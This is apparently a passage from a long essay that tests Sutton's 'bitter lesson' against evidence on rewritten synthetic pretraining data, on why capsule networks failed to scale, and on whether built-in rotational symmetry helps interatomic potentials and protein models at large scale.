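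*Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) also counted the compute needed to produce the rewrites. The share of rewritten text that worked best for general web prediction still rose with the budget, from under 10% at 3×10¹⁸ FLOPs to 32% at 10²². At the larger budget, a model trained on this mixture used about a tenth of the training compute of the model that wrote the rewrites but predicted 10 of 16 kinds of text better, so a teacher's ability does not strictly limit its student's.

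A separate experiment removed most of the teacher's advantage. A rewriter was trained on 5 billion tokens, then rewrote the same text to train a new model of the same size. The rewriter had seen little else apart from 1,000 documents that a stronger model had rewritten as examples of the task. At every size up to 3 billion parameters, the best mixture with rewrites beat the best result from repeating the original text. Some of this gain may be due to a weak baseline, since repetition began to hurt after about three passes, while Kim's well-regularised models trained for 8 to 16 passes.

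So a model can get more out of human text by rewriting it, which makes "a big mistake" too strong. Rogers's narrower claim is better supported. Every rewrite began with a human document, and the largest gains in the compute-limited experiment were on mathematics and code, where the rewriter had learned from specialised human data that the other training text lacked. Javed also has a point about selection, since people chose the four styles of rewriting in Roberts's experiments, and *BeyondWeb* (2025), which presents another rephrasing method, reports that good results require tuning many variables together.

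### Data from checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning is a better way to move beyond human text. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check a model's attempts, which then serve as training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes models trained on millions of their own reasoning chains, whose steps could be verified. Unlike rephrased web pages, these chains can contain correct solutions that nobody has written down, and a computer can check them without a human example. AlphaZero got its data in much the same way, with the rules of the game as the check.

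Pretraining still matters here because a model must sometimes succeed before training can reward it. If it solves a problem on one attempt in ten, 16 attempts will include at least one success about 81% of the time. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, that chance is about 0.0016%, and nearly all the compute is wasted. This is the best argument for Patel's view that human text and learning from experience can work together.

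This is harder to extend to tasks whose results are hard to check. Sutton accepts that a model looking for a proof can have a real goal, but says the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned from that world. Rogers gives the example of a customer-service system that learns from mistakes that harm customers. She also cites AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's view that current reinforcement learning takes more knowledge engineering than pretraining did, which would bring back the kind of human effort Sutton warned about.

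### Which reading survives

Pretraining supports the soft reading well if "human knowledge" means what researchers build into the method. One training objective replaced many hand-designed language systems, and in small experiments even data filters lose their advantage with enough compute. Pretraining doesn't support the hard reading, because with a fixed stock of text, making the model larger soon gains almost nothing, and the remedies are better methods or more data. It also doesn't support the broader claim that systems should discover things for themselves instead of absorbing what people know, since absorbing it has worked extremely well so far.

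Sutton's prediction that learning from experience will win could still come true, but it has no date or compute budget. DeepMind's comparison of Go networks that imitated human players with self-taught ones suggests a good test. Researchers could train one system from a pretrained model and another with no human text, give both the same tasks and compute, and see whether the second overtakes the first. If reinforcement learning ends up using most of the compute but still works best from a pretrained start, both sides could cite the result as support. Sutton said at MIT that he couldn't yet show large-scale examples of his alternative because reliable continual learning is still missing. He had also told Patel that the bitter lesson describes 70 years of history and need not hold for the next 70.

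## Why did capsule networks stay small?

Capsule networks had a famous inventor, good early results and a surge of follow-up methods, but they have never come close to ordinary networks on large photo datasets. They are a useful test of Sutton's argument because they build in the kind of ideas about objects and space that he told researchers to leave out. People have blamed their failure on the design, a fault that appears in deep versions, and the hardware they ran on.

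### Parts that vote for wholes

An ordinary neuron outputs one number, which can show how strongly a feature is present but not how it is placed. Many convolutional networks also pool their results, keeping only the strongest response in each small area and discarding its exact position. Such a network can detect two eyes, a nose and a mouth but fail to detect that they are in the wrong places.

A capsule is a group of neurons that outputs a vector. The vector's length represents the probability that a certain part is in the picture, and its direction represents the part's pose (position, size and orientation) and other properties, such as the thickness of a pen stroke. The capsule then predicts the pose of every larger object the part might belong to. A nose implies a face of a certain size and tilt, and if the mouth implies the same face, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. The strongest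 links between parts and larger objects should form a parse tree, a diagram of which parts belong to which wholes in that picture.

*Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017) presented the first network of this kind that learned to do all of this by itself. Its main argument was about scaling. Convolution can handle an object that moves sideways, but for rotation, stretching and other changes of viewpoint, a network needs more detectors or more labelled pictures, and the number needed grows exponentially with the number of kinds of change. If ten examples cover one kind, covering three kinds takes about a thousand. A capsule network might avoid this, because the relation between a nose and its face stays the same when the head turns, and one matrix can store it. Sabour, Frosst and Hinton therefore expected their hand-built structure to scale better than plain convolution,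 the opposite of what Sutton's essay would suggest.

### One round of routing

Routing by agreement decides how much of each part's output goes to each whole. Part *i* has the output **u**ᵢ, and a learned matrix *W*ᵢⱼ turns it into a prediction for whole *j*. A softmax then turns a set of scores *b*, which start at zero, into coupling coefficients *c*:

$$\hat{\mathbf{u}}_{j|i} = W_{ij}\,\mathbf{u}_i, \qquad c_{ij} = \frac{\exp(b_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(b_{ik})}$$

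Each part's coefficients add up to 1, so it divides its output among the wholes. Each whole adds up what it receives, and a "squashing" function shrinks the sum to a length below 1 without changing its direction:

$$\mathbf{s}_j = \sum_i c_{ij}\,\hat{\mathbf{u}}_{j|i}, \qquad \mathbf{v}_j = \frac{\lVert\mathbf{s}_j\rVert^2}{1+\lVert\mathbf{s}_j\rVert^2}\,\frac{\mathbf{s}_j}{\lVert\mathbf{s}_j\rVert}$$

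Finally the network raises the score of each link whose prediction agrees with the result:

$$b_{ij} \leftarrow b_{ij} + \mathbf{v}_j \cdot \hat{\mathbf{u}}_{j|i}$$

Suppose the parts are a loop and a tail, and the wholes are the digits 9 and 6. In the invented example below, the two parts' predictions roughly match for the 9 but conflict for the 6.

| | Whole: 9 | Whole: 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Loop's prediction | (2, 1) | (0, 2) |
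| Tail's prediction | (2, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Weighted sum, all coefficients 0.5 | (2, 0) | (0, 0.5) |
| Output after squashing | (0.8, 0) | (0, 0.2) |
| Loop's new score | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Tail's new score | 1.6 | −0.2 |
| Loop's new coefficient | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Tail's new coefficient | 0.86 | 0.14 |

With the new coefficients, the output for the 9 grows to a length of 0.91 and the output for the 6 shrinks to 0.09. Sabour and colleagues used three rounds. All three run again for every picture, during training and afterwards.

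### Digits, and then photographs

The 2017 network was shallow, with one convolutional layer followed by two capsule layers. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, it misclassified 0.25% of the 10,000 test images, while a convolutional network with four times as many parameters misclassified 0.39%, a difference of 14 images.

The capsule network's results on two harder digit tests were more impressive. When Sabour and colleagues tested it on overlapping pairs of digits, its error rate was 5.2%, compared with 8.1% for a convolutional network. They also trained both kinds of network on digits that had only been shifted, then tested them on digits that were also slightly rotated or distorted. The capsule network got 79% right and the convolutional one 66%, although their accuracy on undistorted digits was the same.

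Routing helped more on overlapping digits than on plain MNIST. A network with one round of routing uses equal coefficients throughout, so it doesn't really route anything. On overlapping digits, using three rounds instead of one cut the error rate from 7.5% to 5.2%. On plain MNIST, three rounds helped only when the network also had to redraw the digit from its capsule, and the error rate fell only from 0.29% to 0.25%.

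Capsule networks did less well on photographs. An ensemble of seven had an error rate of 10.6% on CIFAR-10, which Sabour and colleagues describe as about what convolutional networks achieved when they were first tried on that dataset. They partly blamed the backgrounds, because a capsule network is meant to account for everything in an image and these backgrounds were too varied for a network of reasonable size to model. They compared capsules to recurrent networks for speech at the start of the century, as an approach that was better in principle but still needed many small insights. This was a loose forecast that capsules would improve, but they did not say when or how much compute it would take.

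Researchers then published many variants, most with new routing rules. *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (Mitterreiter, Koch et al., 2023) reports that the best of these reached 60.07% accuracy on ImageNet, about the level of a single copy of the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. The best transformers and convolutional networks were above 90%, though they used far more data and compute. Nobody had shown that the original capsule design worked on ImageNet.

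### Did the parse tree form?

Mitterreiter and colleagues examined 121 capsule network architectures to see whether the trained networks contain the parse trees they were designed to form. They trained some networks on ordinary MNIST digits placed at random on a larger blank background, then tested them on distorted digits. They trained others on CIFAR-10.

If a network builds a different tree for each picture, a capsule's coupling coefficients should change from picture to picture. The researchers compared this variation with that of an ideal capsule, which, for each picture, sends all its output to one of *n* wholes and chooses each whole equally often. Each of its coefficients is 1 for a fraction 1/*n* of the pictures and 0 for the rest, with a standard deviation of √((1/*n*)(1 − 1/*n*)). They used the comparison to estimate how many wholes a real capsule uses. The table gives averages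 over ten networks with 16 capsules in each layer except the last, which has ten.

| Capsule layer | Destinations used | Dead capsules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 0% |
| 2 | 1.7 | 7% |
| 3 | 1.8 | 56% |
| 4 | 3.8 | 63% |
| 5 (output) | none | 0% |

In the middle layers, each capsule used fewer than two destinations, so its route was nearly fixed before the network received the picture. Every capsule in the first layer was active for every picture, so none could represent a part that appears in only some pictures. Rotating or distorting a picture changed the lengths of the capsules' outputs as well as their directions, though only the directions should have changed.

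Networks with all the routing coefficients fixed at the same value classified pictures better than networks with learned routing. Earlier studies had similar findings. Mitterreiter and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Inyoung Paik and colleagues in which routing did not improve accuracy, and a 2020 study by Jindong Gu and Volker Tresp in which removing routing made a network handle distortion better. In *Capsule Network Is Not More Robust Than Convolutional Network* (2021), Gu, Tresp and Hu examined the design component by component and concluded that capsules had no general advantage over a well-chosen convolutional network. The results on overlapping digits are the only remaining evidence for routing, and Mitterreiter's group did not test overlapping digits.

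I find this a convincing explanation of why capsule networks lost their promised advantages, but a less convincing one of why they stopped improving with size. Vision transformers don't build an explicit parse tree either, and they scale well.

### Capsules that go silent

The dead capsules in the table explain that better. A capsule is dead if its output stays close to zero for every picture. In some of Mitterreiter's other networks, up to 84% of the capsules in a layer were dead, and the parameters attached to them did nothing.

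Capsules die because of how training adjusts the matrices. The adjustment to *W*ᵢⱼ is proportional to the output **u**ᵢ, and the signal that would adjust **u**ᵢ is proportional to *W*ᵢⱼ. Once both are small, neither can grow, so the capsule never recovers. The output layer avoids this problem because the loss acts on it directly. Squashing shrinks the outputs further. The 2017 formula turns an input of length 0.1 into an output of about 0.01, and a second squashing would leave 0.0001. Capsules still died when Mitterreiter and colleagues used a gentler formula.

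Self-attention avoids this problem through a small difference in the softmax. Each receiving token divides a total weight of 1 among the senders, so every receiver gets some input. In capsule routing, each sender instead divides its output among the receivers, and a receiver can end up with almost nothing.

Everett, Zhong and Leontidis (2023), in *Vanishing Activations*, tested whether newer designs had the same problem. They trained three designs with different routing rules on five image datasets, using between one and ten intermediate capsule layers, and counted a capsule as dead if its average activation was 0.01 or less. As the networks got deeper, more capsules died and accuracy fell. In the worst case they describe, a ten-layer network trained to distinguish ten dog breeds, every capsule was dead after 50 passes through the data. Its accuracy was 11.9%, barely better than guessing.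 A three-layer network of the same type kept its capsules alive on MNIST and reached 98.7%. One design, in which each capsule learns its own routing without requiring agreement, held up better than the others, but extra layers didn't improve it.

Very deep convolutional networks were also hard to train until researchers added residual connections, shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it unchanged. Gugglberger, Peer and Rodríguez-Sánchez (2021), in *Training Deep Capsule Networks with Residual Connections*, added them to capsule networks and reported that deeper networks then did better on four image datasets. *Momentum Capsule Networks* (2022) gives a limit of 11 to 16 layers for capsule networks with these shortcuts, depending on the routing rule, while ordinary residual networks can have more than 1,000. Everett and colleagues interpret the same line of work less favourably, as reducing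 the harm from extra depth without producing a gain.

Results from a later design, *ProtoCaps* (2023), fit their reading. It combines shortcuts with a routing rule that needs no repeated rounds. Going from one capsule layer to ten raised its accuracy from 99.4% to 99.5% on MNIST and from 90.9% to 91.6% on pictures of clothing, where two layers had already reached 91.7%. This is a weak test, since MNIST leaves almost no room for improvement and the ten-layer network used only 16% more compute. *Mitigating Vanishing Activations in Deep CapsNets Using Channel Pruning* (Sahu and Altahhan, 2024) reported fewer inactive capsules and better accuracy after removing parts of the network, which is a reason to doubt that capsule networks would benefit from scaling up.

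### The wrong kind of machine

Capsules were also poorly suited to the field's tools, as Paul Barham and Michael Isard of Google found while researching them. *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019), their paper, argued that these tools had become so specialised that they discouraged new ideas. Graphics chips and Google's own AI chips get their speed from a small set of operations, above all large matrix multiplications, for which engineers have written tuned programs. A convolutional layer of capsules multiplies many small matrices instead. It ran reasonably well on an ordinary processor, but no tuned program existed for the chips that nearly all AI researchers used.

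Compilers that generate such programs automatically did not help much. Barham and Isard tried them on a standard convolution and, in one case, got a program eight times slower than the tuned version after an hour of searching. In another case, a compiler called Tensor Comprehensions beat hand-tuned code after 17 minutes, but only for a single operation, and a full network needs many. The fastest way to run convolutional capsules was to rearrange the data so that standard operations could handle it, which meant copying about a hundred times more data than the calculation required.

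Some of this was fixable. In a 2018 student project, *Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions*, Nair and Jiang made training 2.2 times faster. Engineers have since designed special hardware. *FastCaps* (2025) describes one such design, which runs a pruned network with simplified routing on a reprogrammable chip.

Some of the extra computation and memory would be needed on any machine, however, because routing uses a separate matrix for every pair of part and whole. The 2017 network had 1,152 parts and ten wholes, with an 8 × 16 matrix for each pair, so this step alone used about 1.5 million parameters for images 28 pixels wide. For *n* capsules of length *d* in each of two layers, the work grows as *n*²*d*², compared with *n*²*d* + *nd*² for self-attention. With 1,000 capsules of length 64 in each layer, routing takes about 60 times as much work as self-attention, ignoring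 constant factors.

### Unlucky or wrong?

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses capsules as a current example of a much older pattern. The title refers to a research idea winning because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. The paper's main example of an idea that lost is neural networks. Most of the parts needed for deep networks existed by the end of the 1980s, but the processors of the time were bad at matrix multiplication, and about three decades passed before the approach was widely accepted. This changed when researchers began to use graphics chips, which were designed for video games. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team did it with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

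This qualifies Sutton's argument that methods which use more computation win. The argument applies to the kinds of computation that current chips do efficiently, and a general method that needs some other kind may lose for decades. New chips are a slow remedy. Hooker estimates that developing one costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years, and companies usually won't pay that for an unproven idea.

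Supporters of any failed method can say it was unlucky, and Hooker admits that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware. But slow chips make a training run longer and more expensive without changing its result. So one can compare methods by the number of operations or training examples they use, rather than by time or money, and see whether the supposedly unlucky one improves with size.

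Hardware explains why capsule networks stayed small less well than it explains the lost decades of neural networks. Capsules die, meaning they become inactive, because of the arithmetic, which would be the same on any machine. Chips are even less likely to explain the success of equal coefficients, since a processor built for routing would only have sped up a step that made classification worse. By contrast, convolutional networks could already read handwritten postcodes in 1989, and once graphics chips arrived, much the same algorithms kept improving as researchers added layers.

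If a method is eight times slower than it should be, and compute grows fivefold a year as Epoch AI found for language models, its users reach any given scale about 16 months late. Even a hundredfold slowdown delays them by less than three years. Rivals would keep their lead, but nine years after the first paper, capsule researchers could have run far larger experiments than anyone ran in 2017 if the results of small ones had justified it.

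Hardware may still have hurt capsule networks indirectly, because slow experiments allow fewer attempts to fix a design. GANs also seemed unable to scale until researchers found the right changes. I suspect that the 2017 capsule design was wrong and that poor tools made it harder to find a better one.

Capsule networks are a fairly good result for the scaling test. Paik's group reported in 2019 that extra depth didn't improve several kinds of capsule network, and small experiments were enough to show it. Anyone who took that seriously would have been right to look elsewhere. Capsule networks support the bitter lesson less than they appear to. Sutton describes built-in knowledge that helps at first and then gets in the way. A symmetry built in mathematically holds from the start, but capsule networks had to learn to produce the parse tree in training, and the intended knowledge mostly never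 took shape. Their failure is therefore weak evidence about whether a network with a working part-whole hierarchy would scale.

### Capsules in 2025 and 2026

Capsules have not endured, but people still publish work on them, mostly using small image datasets. *Multi-Scale Fruit Capsules* (2026) uses the 2017 style of routing to recognise fruit, with four datasets of about 2,600 to 55,000 images. *Self-Supervised Learning for Pre-training Capsule Networks* (2025) is about medical images, where labelled examples are scarce. Built-in assumptions like those in capsules are most useful when there isn't enough data to learn from, so it makes sense that capsules are still used here. *Multiple Additive Neural Networks for Structured and Unstructured Data* (2026) also uses capsules, and says they make a network's decisions easier to interpret and help it generalise to new data.

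Newer capsule networks have also moved toward the methods that beat them. In *MSPCaps*, Hu, Han and colleagues (2025) start with a residual convolutional network, cut its output into patches as a vision transformer does, and replace the repeated rounds of routing with a single softmax over scaled dot products, which is nearly the attention formula. They claim "remarkable scalability", but their largest model has 10.9 million parameters, less than a fifth as many as the 2012 ImageNet winner, and they test only on MNIST, CIFAR-10, and images of clothing and house numbers.

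Hinton proposed a successor called GLOM in 2021, which represents part-whole hierarchies without routing. Modi and Rawat (2026), in *Modern GLOM*, say that it has yet to be fully implemented. They contrast Sutton's lesson with a "geometrical school" that wants to build in part-whole hierarchies and equivariance, and they hope to combine the two. They present a vocabulary and a design, and plan to report measurements in a later paper. Their previous system learned from DINOv2, a vision transformer that Meta pretrained on 142 million images, and they list this reliance on a model trained at scale among the system's flaws.

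## Do hand-built symmetries still help at large scale?

Symmetry is a fairer test of Sutton's advice than capsule networks were, because designers can build a symmetry into a network exactly. Experiments on molecules and other physical objects only partly support his advice. Large networks can learn rotational symmetry from data very accurately, but in direct comparisons, networks with the symmetry built in have done better for the same amount of computation.

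### What equivariance means

Most of the evidence comes from interatomic potentials, networks that take in the type and position of every atom and predict the total energy and the force on each atom. They learn from quantum-mechanical calculations, which are accurate but slow, and chemists use them to simulate how a molecule or material moves.

If someone rotates a molecule in empty space, its energy stays the same and the force on each atom turns with it. With *X* for the positions, *R* for the rotation, *e* for the energy and *F* for the forces,

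$$e(RX) = e(X), \qquad F(RX) = R\,F(X)$$

The energy is invariant, meaning that rotation doesn't change it, and the forces are equivariant. More generally, a network is equivariant if transforming its input transforms its output in the matching way.

Suppose the force on one atom is (2, 0, 0). If all the atoms are rotated a quarter turn about the vertical axis, the force should become (0, 2, 0). An ordinary network that works from raw coordinates might give (0.1, 1.8, 0), because nothing in its design forces its predictions to rotate with the atoms. Researchers can teach it this relationship by randomly rotating the training examples, a form of data augmentation.

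They can also build the connection into the network. The simplest way is to compute the energy only from distances and angles, which don't change when the molecule rotates. If the network then derives the forces from the energy, as *F* = −∂*e*/∂*X*, they rotate correctly. A more elaborate way is to give the network internal features that rotate with the molecule, either ordinary vectors or higher-order tensors, which describe finer angular patterns. Combining tensors takes special operations that run less efficiently on graphics chips than plain matrix multiplication.

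There are reasonable arguments on both sides. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, point out that the candidates for an ordinary network include almost every possible function, while those for an equivariant network include only functions that obey the symmetry. Training the equivariant network therefore has fewer functions to rule out, which could help even with unlimited data. Qu and Krishnapriyan (2024), in *The Importance of Being Scalable*, apply Sutton's argument to chemistry, arguing that such constraints hinder learning, use graphics chips inefficiently and will probably make performance level off.

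### Proteins without the special machinery

The best-known model to give up equivariance is AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins and the molecules that bind to them. Its predecessor, AlphaFold 2, assigned a position and orientation to each amino acid and then predicted the side-chain angles. AlphaFold 3 uses diffusion to generate the raw coordinates of the atoms. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, found that the network didn't need built-in invariance or equivariance, so they left it out to keep the design simple. AlphaFold 3 was also more accurate on proteins than the previous version.

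But scale may have had little to do with it. The team had already found that removing most of this component's complexity from AlphaFold 2 reduced accuracy only modestly. They also wanted one model for proteins, DNA, drugs and ions, and a description designed for amino acids suited the others badly. AlphaFold 3 also kept much of its predecessor's specialised design. It still stores a list of numbers for every pair of molecular components and processes these pairs in 48 blocks, largely as before.

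Apple's *SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) went much further, dropping the pair representations, the "triangle updates" that refine them, and the alignments of related protein sequences that AlphaFold relies on. It uses mostly standard Transformer blocks, trained on randomly rotated structures. On CASP14, a hard set of proteins, its average score for overall shape (where 1 is a perfect match) rose from 0.611 with 100 million parameters to 0.720 with 3 billion. The larger model did slightly better than ESMFold (0.701), a more specialised model that also works without alignments, but was well behind AlphaFold 2 (0.845).

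SimpleFold also relied on the methods it was meant to replace. About 160,000 of its training structures came from experiments, but the largest version also trained on more than 8 million structures predicted by earlier models, including AlphaFold, and used a separate pretrained language model to encode each protein sequence. Some of the knowledge that designers had built into AlphaFold therefore reached SimpleFold as data. The result shows that a plain Transformer can learn this knowledge, but not that the field could have done without the specialised models.

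### Learning geometry from 102 million examples

The clearest evidence that data can replace built-in geometry comes from AllScAIP, an interatomic potential from Meta and the University of California, Berkeley. Qu, Wood and colleagues built it from ordinary attention (*A recipe for scalable attention-based MLIPs*, 2026). One attention step relates each atom to its neighbours, and another relates every atom to every other. Two optional encodings add information, one about angles and the other about distances. The researchers trained the model with and without both encodings and measured the average force error in thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström.

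| Parameters | Training samples | With encodings | Without | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 4 million | 9.35 | 10.21 | 9% |
| 35 million | 102 million | 6.61 | 7.22 | 9% |
| 85 million | 4 million | 6.88 | 7.55 | 10% |
| 85 million | 102 million | 5.10 | 5.23 | 3% |

With the larger model and the larger dataset, the encodings hardly mattered for forces, and removing them slightly reduced the energy error, from 0.67 to 0.64. The model also ran about 3.6 times as fast without them. More data alone was not enough, since the smaller model lost 9% without the encodings on either dataset. Longer training may also have contributed, because the runs on 102 million samples made ten passes, or about a billion examples, while those on 4 million made 80 passes, or 320 million examples.

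The attention between all atoms became more valuable with more data. Removing it from the 85-million-parameter model that had no encodings raised the force error by 12% with the small dataset and 18% with the large one. This fits Sutton's pattern well, because the component that let the model find its own connections helped more at scale, while the hand-designed features lost most of their value.

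AllScAIP also learned to handle rotation. Qu and colleagues predicted the forces on 1,000 structures, rotated the structures, predicted the forces again and compared the directions. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the agreement rose from 0.68 before training to 0.9999 after it, which corresponds to an angle of less than one degree.

However, neither version of AllScAIP had built-in rotational symmetry, so this experiment did not test its effect. The nearest comparison is with eSEN, an equivariant network that other researchers at Meta had trained on the same data. The version of AllScAIP without encodings had a force error 11% higher than eSEN's with 4 million samples and 10% higher with 102 million. Using 25 times as much data barely changed eSEN's lead on forces. This is only suggestive, because AllScAIP was better on energy and the two networks differ in many other ways.

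### Two experiments that favour built-in symmetry

Brehmer's group at Qualcomm designed a cleaner comparison. The task was to predict how solid objects move as they fall and collide, given their positions at two earlier moments. A physics simulator produced 400,000 sequences, enough for the researchers to train on fresh examples throughout. They compared an ordinary Transformer with one of similar design that had rotations, reflections and shifts in position built in, using budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ FLOPs. The fitted losses were

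$$L_{\text{plain}} = \frac{1.03}{C^{0.268}}, \qquad L_{\text{equivariant}} = \frac{0.14}{C^{0.236}}$$

The equivariant network had about half the loss of the plain Transformer at every budget. By the fitted law, the plain Transformer would need roughly 13 times the compute to match it. The uncertainty ranges of the two exponents overlap, so the results are consistent with a constant advantage. Taken literally, the central estimates imply that the plain Transformer would overtake the equivariant network at around 10²⁷ FLOPs, but that is 100 million times the largest budget in the experiment.

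Built-in symmetry helped even more when data was scarce. But after thousands of passes over a small dataset, the plain Transformer did as well as the equivariant one if the researchers augmented the data by transforming the examples at random. With fresh data, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant network kept its lead. Brehmer and colleagues therefore found two separate benefits of built-in symmetry, and augmentation could replace only the saving in data.

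Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) later found, in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, that the advantage grows with scale. They trained four kinds of interatomic potential on up to 34 million molecular structures, using each structure once. All four use message passing, in which each atom repeatedly collects information from its neighbours.

| Network | Treatment of rotation | Scaling exponent | Loss removed by 10 times the compute |
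|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | No constraint | 0.142 | 28% |
| EGNN | Vectors that rotate with the molecule | 0.173 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 44% |
| eSEN | Higher-order tensors | 0.403 | 60% |

The plain network also had the worst constant, meaning the highest fitted loss at 10¹⁵ FLOPs, the unit of compute in the fits. The networks with built-in symmetry therefore had both better constants and better exponents, whereas Sutton's argument implies a trade-off between the two.

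Training the plain network to respect symmetry didn't close its gap with eSEN. The researchers added a penalty for wrong predictions on five rotated copies of each structure, which multiplied the compute by six and left the exponent unchanged. In another test, they trained for 100 passes over only 1% of the data. Augmentation prevented overfitting and restored the plain network's usual exponent, but eSEN's lead still grew with compute.

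This is the strongest evidence against Sutton's advice on symmetry, but symmetry alone doesn't explain the ranking in the table. GemNet-OC scaled much better than EGNN, even though it carries only quantities that rotation leaves unchanged, while EGNN carries vectors. One likely reason is that each of GemNet-OC's messages combines information about four atoms. A narrower comparison within eSEN is more convincing. Raising the maximum order of its tensors from 2 to 4 improved the exponent, as expected if finer angular features help more at scale.

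### Why the studies disagree

The choice of baseline probably explains much of the disagreement between the two studies. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh wanted to include plain Transformers but found them unstable at larger sizes, so their unconstrained network used message passing. It got worse as they added layers, while the equivariant networks kept improving up to about 12 to 16 layers. Part of the difference in exponents may therefore come from a weak baseline, as happened when researchers compared vision transformers with outdated convolutional networks. Brehmer's baseline was a standard Transformer, and the equivariant network's advantage over it looked constant.

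Comparisons can also overstate the benefit of equivariance. Raising the order of the tensors in a network usually adds parameters, and Qu and Krishnapriyan suspected that the extra parameters explained some of the improvement. They gave simpler versions of EquiformerV2, a leading equivariant network with tensors up to order 6, about as many parameters as the original. A version with no tensors above order 0 had comparable errors. But this version still used only rotation-invariant features, so the experiment casts more doubt on compute-intensive tensors than on symmetry itself. Qu and Krishnapriyan also matched networks by parameter count, whereas Ngo and Ravanbakhsh compared them by compute.

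The results can also depend on how a study measures compute. In Brehmer's experiments, two networks with the same nominal FLOPs could differ in training time by up to a factor of ten, partly because the equivariant software used the chips inefficiently. That could cancel most of a 13-fold saving. To check for this, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh refitted their curves using GPU-hours on identical hardware, and stronger symmetry still gave steeper improvement.

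Engineers can also fix slow software. Kavanagh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Equivariant Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation*, made two equivariant designs, NequIP and Allegro, 5 to 10 times faster to train with better-compiled code, specialised programs for the tensor operations and lower-precision arithmetic. Training on up to 113 million structures then took about 100 to 750 GPU-hours. Their largest model matched eSEN's overall score on a standard materials benchmark and ran about ten times as fast. Because eSEN is also equivariant, this comparison doesn't test whether symmetry improves accuracy. The speedups do weaken the objection that equivariant networks are too slow to scale, and suggest that some of the slowness attributed to symmetry was another case of Hooker's hardware lottery.

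The amount and kind of data differ as well. Brehmer's networks trained on an endless supply of simulated collisions and Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's trained on each molecule once, while AllScAIP made 10 to 80 passes over its data. The number of structures can also be a poor measure of how much new information they contain. When Kavanagh and colleagues moved from 10.5 million structures to 113 million, their predictions of thermal conductivity improved along a power law, but those of which materials are stable improved much less. Most of the new structures were distorted versions of materials already in the smaller set, which add information about forces but no new chemistry. *Are Scaling Laws of Universal MLIPs Universal?* (2026) notes that most earlier scaling studies of these models varied the number of structures without checking how the result depends on the sampling or the test. An exponent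 for force error on one dataset may therefore be a poor guide to how performance scales on another task.

A more decisive experiment would repeat Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's comparison using the same data, but with a stable attention model such as AllScAIP as the baseline and compute measured in GPU-hours. Until someone does this, a constant advantage for rotational symmetry seems better supported than a growing one.

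### Tuned assumptions in language models

Language has no exact symmetry like rotation, but small language models can still gain from assumptions that suit their data. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained over 6,000 models with 40 to 120 million parameters on seven datasets, including web text, program code and school mathematics. They replaced the usual activation function with an adjustable curve and added another curve to the attention layers, using 64 numbers to describe each curve. They first learned the curves on one dataset, then froze them and trained new models from scratch.

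Tuning the curves to each dataset improved training on all seven. In one test on mathematics, accuracy rose from 86.2% to 87.0% with four layers and from 88.4% to 89.7% with twelve, so the gain didn't shrink in the deeper model. The benefits often didn't carry over to other subjects. Models with curves tuned on mathematics did worse than standard Transformers on ordinary language, although models with curves tuned on language roughly matched them on mathematics.

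These results count against using one fixed design for everything, but they hardly support hand-built structure. The method arguably follows Sutton's advice, because the curves were learned in training and nobody had to understand how mathematics differs from prose. The tuning also takes extra compute, and Teney and colleagues leave open whether the gains persist in much larger models.

### Which assumptions survive

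All of the supposedly unconstrained models have some built-in physics. AllScAIP uses only relative positions, so shifting a whole molecule can't change its energy. It also treats atoms as an unordered set and adds up contributions from individual atoms, so the energy of two molecules far apart is the sum of their separate energies. Brehmer's plain Transformer also ignores the order of its inputs. It combines its predictions for each object into a single shift and rotation, which stops solid objects from bending and substantially improved results in early tests. The studies therefore compare models with more and less built-in structure, but none of them tests a model with no such structure.

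Energy conservation is the most instructive of the constraints that remain. If a network derives the forces from an energy, they do no net work on an atom that travels around a loop and returns to its starting point while the other atoms stay still. A network that predicts forces directly doesn't guarantee this. Its errors can add energy to a simulation at every step, and simulating even 300 trillionths of a second takes about 300,000 steps. Creed, Rein and colleagues (2026), in *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models*, warn that such forces can make simulations unstable and spoil predictions of how materials vibrate.

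Ordinary test error doesn't reveal this problem. On the large dataset, the version of AllScAIP that predicts forces directly, which the researchers used to test the encodings, had a force error of 5.24, compared with 5.78 for the version that conserves energy. Someone choosing by the scaling curve for force error alone would pick the direct version and might get worse simulations. Developers can get much of the benefit of both by training with direct forces first, which takes less compute, and then switching to forces derived from the energy for a short final stage.

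Locality, the assumption that each atom interacts only with others within a certain distance, is doing less well. Many interatomic potentials use this assumption, which saves a lot of computation but is only approximately true. In a test that compresses and stretches groups of molecules, the direct version of AllScAIP had an energy error of 10 millielectronvolts, compared with 110 for a medium-sized eSEN trained on the same data. The energy-conserving version had an error of 36. Kavanagh's group found a similar weakness in Allegro, in which atoms interact over a shorter range than in NequIP. Allegro's thermal conductivity errors were consistently larger than NequIP's, and the shorter range explained most of the difference.

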